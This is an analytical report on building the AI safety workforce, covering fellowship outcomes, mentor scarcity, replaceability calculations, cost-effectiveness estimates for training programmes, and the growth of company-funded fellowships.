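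In 2026 the field had most to gain from programmes that produce founders, experienced managers and grantmakers. Grantmakers can also get such programmes started. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, set up a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

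It is less clear that training more beginners would relieve the shortage. 80,000 Hours warns that even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get, because funders trust few people with decisions worth millions of dollars. Muehlhauser has hired several people straight from university or graduate school, and they moved large sums within 18 months. But he wrote that he can take on only so many before he needs more experienced people to manage them.

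## Junior applicants, scarce mentors and replaceability

Many more people want to start a career in AI safety than the field's experienced researchers can supervise. Muehlhauser can take on only a few beginners before he needs another manager, and research organisations have the same problem. A programme that trains one more beginner may therefore change who gets a job without adding anyone to the field.

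### From introductory course to job

The field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation describe the usual route into AI safety research in their 2026 post *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which announced a new training programme. A newcomer takes an introductory course with BlueDot Impact, learns machine learning engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, and does a first project with a mentor through SPAR. Kairos (2026) runs SPAR and describes it as the field's largest research training programme. The newcomer then does a more selective fellowship, such as MATS, before taking a junior research job.

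BlueDot has reached at least 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. More than 630 researchers have been through MATS. Both totals cover several years. For 2026 alone, Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. They expect fellowships for other kinds of work to train about 300.

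The larger figure is a projection that covers 20 programmes, including some in policy research. It combines public and private information with extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of about 2,000 but credits it to Kairos and Constellation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, gives the same range of 2,000 to 2,500, so all three figures probably come from one estimate. The figure of 300 covers seven programmes and comes mainly from public data.

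Adding up places also counts some people more than once. One researcher listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) had already completed fellowships at MATS and LASR Labs, and all three programmes are among the 20. He may not have done them in the same year, but a total over several years would count him three times.

The evidence on acceptance rates is weaker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but the figure comes from its author's research, which was unpublished at the time. MATS may be less selective. One applicant's account, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), puts its usual acceptance rate at 5 to 8 per cent. The applicant had heard that the latest round accepted 8 per cent.

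There are far fewer new jobs than new fellows. If the field grew by 40 per cent in 2026, its average annual rate from 2022 to 2025, it would add about 440 jobs to the 1,100 McAleese counted, or about 880 if he counted only half of them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites reports that around 80 per cent of alumni from MATS and several other programmes went on to work in the field. At that rate, a year's fellows would fill about 1,800 jobs. Some fellows will replace people who leave, and others will have done more than one fellowship, but even so, the 80 per cent rate is unlikely to hold for all 20 programmes.

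### How supervision limits hiring

More money would not create enough jobs for all these junior applicants. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. He concluded that a major obstacle for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spare look for people who need very little supervision.

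A rough calculation shows why organisations are so selective about junior applicants. Suppose a junior researcher works 40 hours a week, and an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth six of the junior's. Two hours of supervision a week then takes up the equivalent of 12 junior hours, so the organisation gains 28. If the junior needs five hours of supervision, it gains only 10, and if the junior needs seven, it loses two. Juniors may improve with practice, but an organisation with no supervision to spare cannot easily wait for that.

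It is hard to tell from an application how much help someone will need. The employers MATS spoke to relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong recommendation from someone they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for several months. Some organisations thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

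Some places went unfilled for reasons other than a shortage of supervisors. Some large organisations could have managed more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. Frontier AI companies prefer to have their own engineers put safety methods into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. In governance, technically strong candidates often did not understand how government works, which is difficult to learn without working there.

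MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field and held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. Teichman summarised his impressions instead of counting answers, so the report does not show how many of the 23 interviewees described the same shortage or how many juniors a senior researcher can manage. MATS also has an interest in the result because it trains people for these jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that research by BlueDot also found a need for senior researchers, but warns that much of the published evidence on hiring comes from MATS and a few other sources.

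However, people described a similar problem when the field was much smaller. After its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours tried to explain in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* why effective altruism organisations valued their staff so highly but turned away good applicants. All of the organisations had fewer than 30 people. They could train only a few newcomers at a time, did not immediately trust new staff with important tasks, and worried that one bad hire could undo the work of several good ones. One commenter added that even a senior person managing juniors full-time could not manage dozens at once.

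Growth in the field need not worsen this shortage, because juniors can become supervisors. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise four juniors. If no seniors leave and half of the juniors can supervise after four years, the number of supervisors triples, growing by 32 per cent a year. If only a tenth of the juniors can, it grows by 9 per cent a year. Technical staff grew by about 26 per cent a year between McAleese's two counts, so supervision would keep up in the first case but fall far behind in the second. If supervision falls behind, a programme that helps a capable researcher learn to manage may add more jobs than one that trains ten beginners.

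MATS now runs three rounds a year, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research (MATS, 2026). Each additional round takes more of the mentors' time. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with their own ambitious projects, which gives them longer to develop the independence that employers want (MATS, 2026).

### What a hire adds

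When applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, part of what a successful applicant does would have happened anyway. This is replaceability. To work out what a hire adds, start with the value of their work in the job and subtract the value of what the next candidate would have done there. Then add the value of what the next candidate does instead, and subtract what the hire would have done elsewhere:

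(hire's work − next candidate's work in the same job) + next candidate's other work − hire's other work.

The table works through two invented cases. It assumes that the hire would not otherwise have done anything useful for AI safety.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hire's work | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Value of the next candidate's work in the same job | $190,000 | $80,000 |
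| Hire adds, if the next candidate leaves the field | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Hire adds, if the next candidate does $60,000 of work in a job that would otherwise stay empty | $70,000 | $180,000 |

If the gap between the hire and the next candidate is small, taking the job can do harm. If the hire gave up other safety work worth $50,000 and the next candidate left the field, the field would lose $40,000. The result depends just as much on what the next candidate does. If they take a second job that somebody else would have had, the same calculation applies to that person, and the chain continues until someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or gives up.

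Few people have tried to measure the gap. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covers 25 people at a meeting for leaders of organisations that build the effective altruism movement. It asked how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average answer was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They put the cost of leaving the post empty at $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. In both cases, the first choice's advantage over the second was about a third of the value of filling the post.

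These averages are uncertain. Answers to the same question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. Respondents also knew how well their hires had turned out but had to imagine how the runners-up would have done. Most of them ran movement-building organisations, so the gap in AI safety research could be quite different.

The survey also shows how much replaceability matters for field-building. On average, respondents valued gaining a person with the lifetime impact of a typical junior hire at $2,037,500 to the movement. Rethink Priorities infers that a project recruiting one such person a year would seem to justify a budget of $2 million. But if in each job the recruit displaces someone who would have done two-thirds as much good and who then leaves the movement, the recruit is worth only about $680,000. The full $2 million is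 right only if the recruit fills jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, or if everyone they displace finds equally valuable work.

### Whether many applicants make a hire replaceable

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) uses a spreadsheet to show that the effect of more applicants on the best applicant's lead over the second depends on how unevenly ability is spread. As more people apply, the lead soon falls to a modest level of about 0.3 standard deviations if ability is spread like height, but it can grow if ability is spread like income, with a few people far above the rest.

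Suppose each standard deviation above the median multiplies a person's output by about 2.7. The best of 100 applicants is then typically about 12 times as productive as the median applicant, and the second-best about 8.5 times. With 1,000 applicants, the figures are about 25 and 19. The second-best applicant is closer to the best in percentage terms, but the absolute difference has grown from about 3.5 times the median person's output to about 6. According to 80,000 Hours, the absolute difference stays roughly constant as the pool grows if the multiplier is about 1.5, and shrinks if it is lower.

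80,000 Hours did not know which pattern fits real jobs. It had seen some evidence that even doctors' output is spread like height, but suspected that research is more uneven. Applicants may also be more alike than people in general, because weak candidates rule themselves out and very strong ones want more senior jobs. The first choice's expected lead also fell when 80,000 Hours added random errors to employers' judgements, because the person an employer ranks first is not always the best.

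The argument also applies mainly to organisations that hire one person at a time. In the uneven version of the model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the best two. A fellowship with 50 places could probably swap its last few fellows for the next few on the list and lose very little, though its best fellow may still be very hard to replace.

In its 2026 article, 80,000 Hours is more confident. It argues that only a small fraction of the hundreds of applicants for some jobs have what employers want, and that these few tend to get several offers. As a result, the best candidate is often much better than the next. The argument is plausible, but it relies on what employers have told 80,000 Hours, which recruits people into the field and may have reason to think well of that work. Employers who struggle to choose between similar applicants are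 also less likely to complain about a gap, so these reports may overstate how common such gaps are.

### Why rejection rates mislead

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* compares fellowships with acceptance rates below 3 per cent to Ivy League universities. These rates count applications, and one person can send many, so a low rate does not by itself show that the field has far more good people than it can use. Suppose fellowships offer 2,250 places in a year and accept 3 per cent of 75,000 applications. If each person applies to five programmes, there are 15,000 applicants, and 15 per cent of them get a place. If each person applies to ten, the share rises to 30 per cent.

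Repeat applications also change the quality of the pool. UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model in which rejected applicants move on to the next employer. The employers that pay best and judge talent well take most of the strongest people, leaving the others a weaker pool. An organisation that people apply to later could receive 300 applications, mostly from people others have already rejected. Its best applicant may then be much better than its second-best, even though its acceptance rate matches that of the organisation everyone applied to first.

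According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, and at least a few governance fellowships have done the same. An extra good applicant to one of these programmes displaces nobody, so the field gains a whole additional fellow. Unfilled places are hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of space keeps good applicants out. The organisers may be right that few applicants are good enough, or they may be missing some who are. Large fellowships receive thousands of applications in each round, which leaves reviewers little time for each one, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

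### Managers, operations staff and founders

The field can be short of people for other work even when competition for research jobs is strong. Kairos and Constellation believe that training has become too focused on research. They write that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for programme managers, field-builders and other generalists often attract five or fewer qualified ones, despite hundreds of applications. They count applicants as qualified only if they are generally competent, care strongly about the mission and know the field reasonably well.

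For a field-building programme, this difference could matter more than the size of the field. Suppose every qualified applicant is equally likely to be the best, and the first choice is worth $88,737 more than the second, which was the average for junior posts in the 2024 survey. A research job that already has 40 qualified applicants then gains about $2,200 on average from one more, because the newcomer has a 1 in 41 chance of being the best. A generalist job with three gains about $22,000. If nobody qualified has applied, one good applicant is worth the full $272,222 of filling the post. The gap is unlikely to be the same for every job, as this example assumes, but the example shows how the value of two recruits who join at the same time can differ by a factor of more than 100.

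The evidence for these shortages is mostly anecdotal. Kairos and Constellation do not name the organisations whose hiring they describe, and they were advertising a programme to train generalists. But other organisations have reported similar trouble. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship. At the same time, it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people.

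The difference in training numbers is less convincing. In 2026, about seven or eight people will go through research fellowships for every one who goes through another kind, but Kairos and Constellation also estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Training therefore roughly matches the present mix of jobs. It produces too many researchers only if organisations now need a different mix, or if people trained for other roles do not take them. Kairos finds that most participants in Pathfinder, its fellowship for organisers of university groups, go on to research. The fellowship counts towards the 300, but Pathfinder and a few places on another programme lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

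Kairos and Constellation see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10 per cent, but think there are far too few strong ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly concludes that new research programmes would still help if they attracted more senior people or filled particular gaps, such as information security. It also singles out research managers, who keep projects on track and help researchers develop. Managers need not be outstanding researchers, so some people who would be replaceable in a research job could do more good in management.

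AI safety organisations can usually hire finance and legal operations staff from outside the field, since they don't need to know much about AI safety. Programme managers more often need to know who does what in the field and which projects matter. Heads of operations are especially scarce because they need both professional experience and commitment to the mission, and organisations mostly find young people with the commitment or experienced people without it. A growing organisation that cannot fill this post may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford.

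Part of the shortage may come from where organisations look for people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that almost no groups outside AI safety and effective altruism have people with field-building experience. One reader called this claim astounding, citing the environmental, labour and civil rights movements, which have spent decades recruiting and organising people. If organisers from those movements could learn enough about AI safety in a few months, training beginners would be a slow way to fill the gap. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large scale.

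It is even less clear that the field lacks founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, but it found no reliable count and no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders. The problem may be a lack of support for would-be founders. Kairos and Constellation remark that generalists could once prove themselves by starting projects in a small field with plenty of gaps. The field now has more institutions to coordinate with, and newcomers without connections find it harder to start.

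Training for other roles is growing from a low base. The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced, took 27 people in its first round in summer 2026, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. Kairos had three staff in January 2026. It has since raised $50 million and is hiring for ten roles, so it now competes for the scarce generalists it wants to train.

### What happens to rejected applicants

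Replaceability depends on what unsuccessful candidates do next. Even if the number of jobs at established organisations is fixed, a programme that brings in more people can enlarge the field if those who are turned down find useful work elsewhere. If most of them leave the field, much of the money spent on attracting them is wasted.

Applying itself takes a lot of time. The applicant who described the 2026 winter fellowships spent 22 hours on MATS: four on the general application, 13 on questions for particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The applicant received no offer, although some of the answers were useful for other applications. MATS accepts 8 per cent of applicants, which means 12 or 13 applications per place. If each applicant spends only four hours, they together spend about 50 hours for each place, and later stages add more.

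Rejected applicants may get in if they try again, but they can also lose years trying. The commenter who discussed junior and senior roles in 2018 imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs talented people. She gives up a promising career, applies repeatedly without success and ends up worse off than when she started. To avoid this, the commenter wanted organisations to publish how many people compete for each place and suggest what unsuccessful applicants could do instead. 80,000 Hours planned to direct more people towards government agencies and other large employers that could train many newcomers at once.

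Such alternatives are harder to find in some countries. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* wrote that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical people. A policy researcher in Nairobi who is rejected may therefore have nowhere else to apply.

No one knows how many good people the field loses this way. A fellowship may reject someone only because a particular mentor had no room, and a similar programme may have different criteria. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling such applicants that they met the standard, listing other programmes in rejection emails, and letting people who nearly got into one fellowship go straight to an interview at another. Programmes could also share a database of promising applicants, since many application forms already ask applicants for permission to pass on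 their details.

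## What field-building programmes achieve

Although fellowships turn away most of their applicants, some funders of field-building think too few people are doing it. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the researchers and policy staff now joining large safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding or helping to lead a field-building organisation. 80,000 Hours quotes her claim with approval in its 2026 career review, which calls field-building "badly neglected".

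Both mean that field-building is short of people, not money. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about as much as Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. But an applicant who has organised a fellowship may not impress employers outside AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is easier to move from direct work into field-building than back. One reader of Bergal's essay suggested a kind of insurance, in which Coefficient Giving would encourage promising people to start field-building projects and pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they could not find another decent job.

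### The multiplier argument

If you spend a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, you nearly double what you will achieve, because the field gains a second career and loses only a few weeks of yours. Bergal calls this the naive case for field-building. It depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you.

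In general, field-building does more good than direct work if

people reached × increase in each person's chance of joining × value of each new career

is greater than the value of the direct work given up. Imagine a researcher who gives up ten years of research to teach a course to 500 people. If the course makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to spend 20 years in the field, it adds ten careers, or 200 years of work. Even if the newcomers are only a tenth as productive as the researcher, that is worth 20 years of the researcher's time, twice what the field lost. But if the course raises each student's chance by only half a percentage point, the gain is worth five years and the researcher should have stayed in research.

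Growth in the field does not by itself weaken this argument. If crowding halves the value of another researcher, it also halves the value of the research the field-builder gives up. So field-building can still be a better choice than research even if both do much less good than they did in 2015.

A researcher who turns down a popular job gives up less impact if someone else would have filled it, which supports Bergal's advice to recent hires. But for the same reason, recruits add less if they then compete for the same few jobs.

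The calculation also ignores what recruits would otherwise have done. Another reader asked Bergal why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should work on AI safety. The reader had met dozens of people in similar positions who seemed to feel pressure to switch. A third reader replied that two doctors with backgrounds in public health were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Moving them may have been a good idea, but the net gain is smaller than the value of their new work because public health lost two good doctors.

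Bergal has no rigorous way to compare field-building with the direct work people would give up for it, so she offers her own intuitions and those of colleagues. The most useful opinion comes from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, which employs safety researchers and is one of the organisations she thinks should lose staff. He did not know how many of those hires could start a field-building organisation, but thought any who could should strongly consider it. He also thought MATS, which trains researchers, was at least competitive with Redwood as a way to get more safety research done.

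### What people say changed their careers

Most of Bergal's evidence concerns how easily careers can be changed. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers. Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

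| Influence | Share of respondents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25 per cent | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20 per cent | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12 per cent | 38 |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | 11 per cent | 37 |
| MATS | 2 per cent | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 2 per cent | 5 |

These answers are strong evidence that people's careers are not too chaotic to influence. But the survey left out people who joined a university group and then went into other fields, so it doesn't show how often groups change careers, which you need to know to apply the multiplier argument. Groups changed careers quite often if the 82 people who named one were among 1,000 members, but rarely if they were among 50,000.

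Bergal points out other weaknesses in the survey. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations, and respondents may have thought of its grantees more readily because it ran the survey. The answers also mainly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now. MATS and the online course, an early version of BlueDot's, were new then, so the survey provides very little evidence about either programme now that both are much larger.

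An important influence may also only have brought forward a career that would have happened anyway. Bergal asked several people how they came to their present work, choosing cases she thought showed high impact. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance, guessed that meeting people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped her up by about six months. But Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". If a recruit works in the field for 20 years, causing the whole career adds 40 times as much work as bringing it forward by six months.

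Hobbhahn also credited a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and the money donors gave him to start Apollo. He may have needed all three. If so, each funder could truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without its help, but adding up the three claims would count Apollo three times.

### What happened to BlueDot's students

BlueDot has tried to work out how many of its students would have joined the field anyway. In 2022 it had 450 applicants for its alignment course and offered places to 342, including 18 who already worked on AI safety. Two years later, 123 of the 342 worked on it more or less full-time, 105 of them newcomers. When they applied, 85 of the newcomers had said they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have joined without the course.

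BlueDot took full credit for the careers of 20 of these 105 people and thought it had helped the other 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better. Even 20 may be too many, because ChatGPT came out between the course and the follow-up and might have interested some of them in AI safety anyway. The careers of the 108 applicants who received no offer would have provided a rough comparison.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £7,500 for each of the 20, or £30,000 each if only five joined because of the course. Both figures look very low compared with the value of a junior hire's career, roughly $2 million in Rethink Priorities' survey, even after allowing for replaceability.

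80,000 Hours uses a simpler calculation for BlueDot as a whole. If nearly 1,000 former students work full-time in the field, and the courses made each of them about 10 per cent more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. 80,000 Hours divides these among a team of seven, giving about 14 careers each. BlueDot now says it has 20 staff, which would reduce the figure to about five each, still far more than most people could achieve through direct work. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but it is lower than the share BlueDot claimed for its 2022 course.

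The 80,000 Hours figure of nearly 1,000 BlueDot graduates working in the field is harder to accept. McAleese counted only about 1,100 full-time workers in the whole field in 2025, so BlueDot would have taught almost all of them. More likely, the field is larger than he thought, or 80,000 Hours counts jobs that he would leave out. Some students already worked in the field before they took a course, so BlueDot cannot have recruited them. BlueDot makes a stronger claim on its home page, that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. It also teaches biosecurity, so some of those roles may have little to do with AI.

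### What happened to fellows

MATS reports that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded active start-ups in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found a similar share working in AI safety among 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. He produced the figure quickly, without formally defining AI safety work. The dataset also leaves out people who did not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who may be more likely to have left the field.

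Many of the people behind these figures do not have jobs at safety organisations. One of Bergal's readers quoted an earlier analysis of MATS alumni, in which 49 per cent were employed or interning in alignment or related research and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. MATS found that 61 per cent of the fellows in its 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, but a third were pursuing independent research, which leaves them vulnerable to another shortage of grants like the one in 2023.

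The larger problem is that selective fellowships choose people who were already likely to succeed. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship added 30 people. If 70 would have, it added 10. MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 round a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. With 100 fellows, those two items would cost $90,000 per added person in the first case and $270,000 in the second, before housing, travel, staff and mentors' time.

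A fellowship can be worth the money even if it adds few people to the field. Fellows do useful research during the programme, and those who would have joined anyway may do better work afterwards. Some start organisations that employ others. A count of alumni who stayed in the field does not measure these benefits.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, tried to compare very different programmes using one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a professional machine learning scientist of average ability, working at peak productivity. The research must be as relevant to AI safety as work on adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it.

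The Center for AI Safety's model measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which weight each year of work by who does it and how relevant it is to safety. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a scientist's, and a doctoral student's counts a tenth as much as a scientist's. The model treats research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and gives some machine learning research no safety value. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants would produce with it minus the number they would produce without it.

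*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with an invented programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, starts research after two years and continues until year 60. With the programme, they would work on adversarial robustness. Without it, they would work on something of no value for safety. Each student therefore adds

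0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs.

Ten students add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million, before accounting for the Center's view that research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay. With that discount, the programme produces about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

The full model also allows for differences in ability, changes in productivity over a career, and people who leave AI research. The Center used it to estimate the value of four student programmes and compare it with that of funding researchers directly.

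| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| The Center's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| The Center's research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Five years' funding for a doctoral student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
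| One year's funding for a scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

According to these estimates, a dollar spent on undergraduate stipends does twice as much good as a dollar spent on a scientist, even though the Center assumed the scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and would switch from irrelevant work to research on trojans. The Center's summer course, which it had already discontinued, did badly, so the Center cannot have set out simply to promote its own programmes.

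However, the Center described its inputs as "first-pass guesses", most of them made after a moment's thought. Its judgements about which research is relevant affect the estimates most. It acknowledged that a programme's estimated value could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance, so a twofold advantage over direct funding means very little. The student group was a composite of several real ones, and the organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check its figures.

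The 20 per cent discount is largely an assumption about crowding. The Center argued that new research topics often grow exponentially, and that a researcher has far more influence in a field of three people than in a field of 300. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer's value falls by 20 per cent a year when the field grows by 25 per cent a year, and McAleese's growth rate for technical staff is close to 25 per cent. At the Center's discount rate, a programme run in 2026 would do about half as much good as an identical one run in 2023.

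Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful once better AI models exist would reject this discount. To give up one year of research today, the Center would want six years of research eight years from now, while someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable with each year of delay would accept less than three months.

### The value of one more programme

Even a programme with an excellent record may have little use for more money. The Center also used QARYs to assess events for professional researchers. It estimated that a social event at a large machine learning conference produced 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 85 times as many as the undergraduate stipends, because the event cost only about $5,200. But an organiser could not expect 29,000 QARYs from spending $1 million on it, since a conference has a limited number of researchers who might come. Under the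 Center's model, a workshop or prize would make better use of a large budget.

BlueDot's results may show a similar decline. About 36 per cent of the people it admitted in 2022 were working on AI safety two years later, compared with 14 per cent of all the people it had reached by the time of 80,000 Hours' review. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of the later students had had less time to find a job and may have wanted something different from the course. Administering a course took one person three months of full-time work in 2022, but about a fifth of a full-time job by 2024. If the cost per student fell as fast as the share of students who joined the field, each recruit cost no more than before.

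Past results are also a poor guide to the value of expanding a fellowship. Kidd, who directs MATS, wanted to increase each summer and winter round from 100 fellows to 120. The 80 per cent figure describes people who graduated before 2025. The value of the expansion depends on the 20 extra people in each round, who would otherwise have been turned away, and on whether MATS can find good mentors for them.

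Bergal gives some reasons to expect the next programme to do well. In her experience, most books, blogs and videos reach few people, while a programme or event can change careers without being exceptionally good. She would like to see more retreats where students meet professionals, introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events for people in the middle of their careers. These could reach people existing courses miss. For example, the Tarbell Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours praises, trains journalists to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. Its graduates do not have to compete for research jobs.

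Another of Bergal's readers expected donations from Anthropic's staff to make good people and projects scarcer than money. Programmes take time to set up and produce graduates, so the reader thought they should start before the donations arrive.

Bergal thinks the advantage of field-building over technical grants has probably shrunk. When she split her time between the two in 2021, she thought field-building did several times as much good, perhaps ten times as much. She now thinks the opportunities in technical safety have become significantly better. Better research projects also give new recruits more useful work to do, so field-building has not necessarily become less valuable.

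Most of the people making this case have a stake in it. Bergal funds field-building, and her employer is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a field-building organisation that thanked her for comments on its review. BlueDot and MATS report their own results and use them to recruit students. These people also know the programmes best, and their close involvement may be why they value them. But they rely on much of the same evidence and often on each other's judgements, so their agreement is weaker support than independent agreement would be.

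A large fellowship could measure the value of an extra place more directly by choosing at random among applicants close to its admission threshold, then comparing the careers of those it admitted and those it rejected. Clay has asked for help estimating how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and says several fellowship leaders want to know.

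## What AI companies and governments now pay for

Some fellows would have entered the field without a donor's help, because a company or government would have trained them. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. Donors who fund similar training may now get less for their money than when hardly anyone else paid for it.

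### When another payer displaces a donor

Suppose a donor spends $1 million on training ten researchers. The table shows what the field gains if a company with its own fellowship would otherwise have trained none, some or all of them.

| | Fellows the company would have trained | People the field gains | Donor's cost per person gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 0 | 10 | $100,000 |
| Partial displacement | 6 | 4 | $250,000 |
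| Full displacement | 10 | 0 | No gain |

The table assumes that the company leaves its places empty when the donor takes the people who would have filled them. If it gives those places to the next applicants on its list, the field gains ten people in every row, though some of them may be weaker. The donor's effect therefore depends on whether the company trains fewer people as a result. A company with a fixed number of places would probably still fill them if it had thousands of good applicants, but would probably train fewer people if it couldn't find enough good ones. Many research fellowships do accept fewer people than they have room for.

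A donor's money can also go further when someone else pays part of the cost. Suppose training someone costs $100,000 and employing them costs $200,000 a year. If donors pay for everything, the training and five years of research cost them $1.1 million. If a company pays the salary, donors get the same five years for $100,000. MATS graduates who could not get grants in 2023 needed this kind of second payer. However, the company decides what the researcher works on, so the five years may be worth less to the donor.

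### Company fellowships and grants

Anthropic began its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and the next group is due to start in January 2027. Fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to Anthropic's job listing, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Pay and computing total about $127,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time. MATS offered $27,000 for the same two items in summer 2026. At Anthropic's current rates, 200 four-month fellowships would cost about $25 million.

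Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, published papers or previous experience of machine learning, so the company competes with donor-funded programmes for newcomers as well as established researchers. More than 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. More than 35 per cent of fellows in past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic, though the company might have hired some of them anyway.

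Not every place in Anthropic's fellows program is for safety research. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, lists five tracks for the January group. Two are in safety and security, and one is in economics and policy. The other two are in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, and the performance of machine learning systems. Work on either can help make models more powerful, so counting all of Anthropic's fellows would overstate what the company does for safety.

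OpenAI started its own Safety Fellowship in September 2026. It runs until February 2027 and gives outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The topics include privacy, preventing misuse, and overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

OpenAI's earlier grants were small. Its non-profit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Of this, $950,000 went to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Another $1 million went to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since closed.

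The Meridian Institute was also the first administrator of the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, started the fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million and gave away most of it in 2024 and 2025. The Forum has announced no new recipients in 2026 and seems to be winding the fund down, according to Manifund. A donor who stopped funding academics in 2024 because the companies had begun funding them would have needed to start again in 2026.

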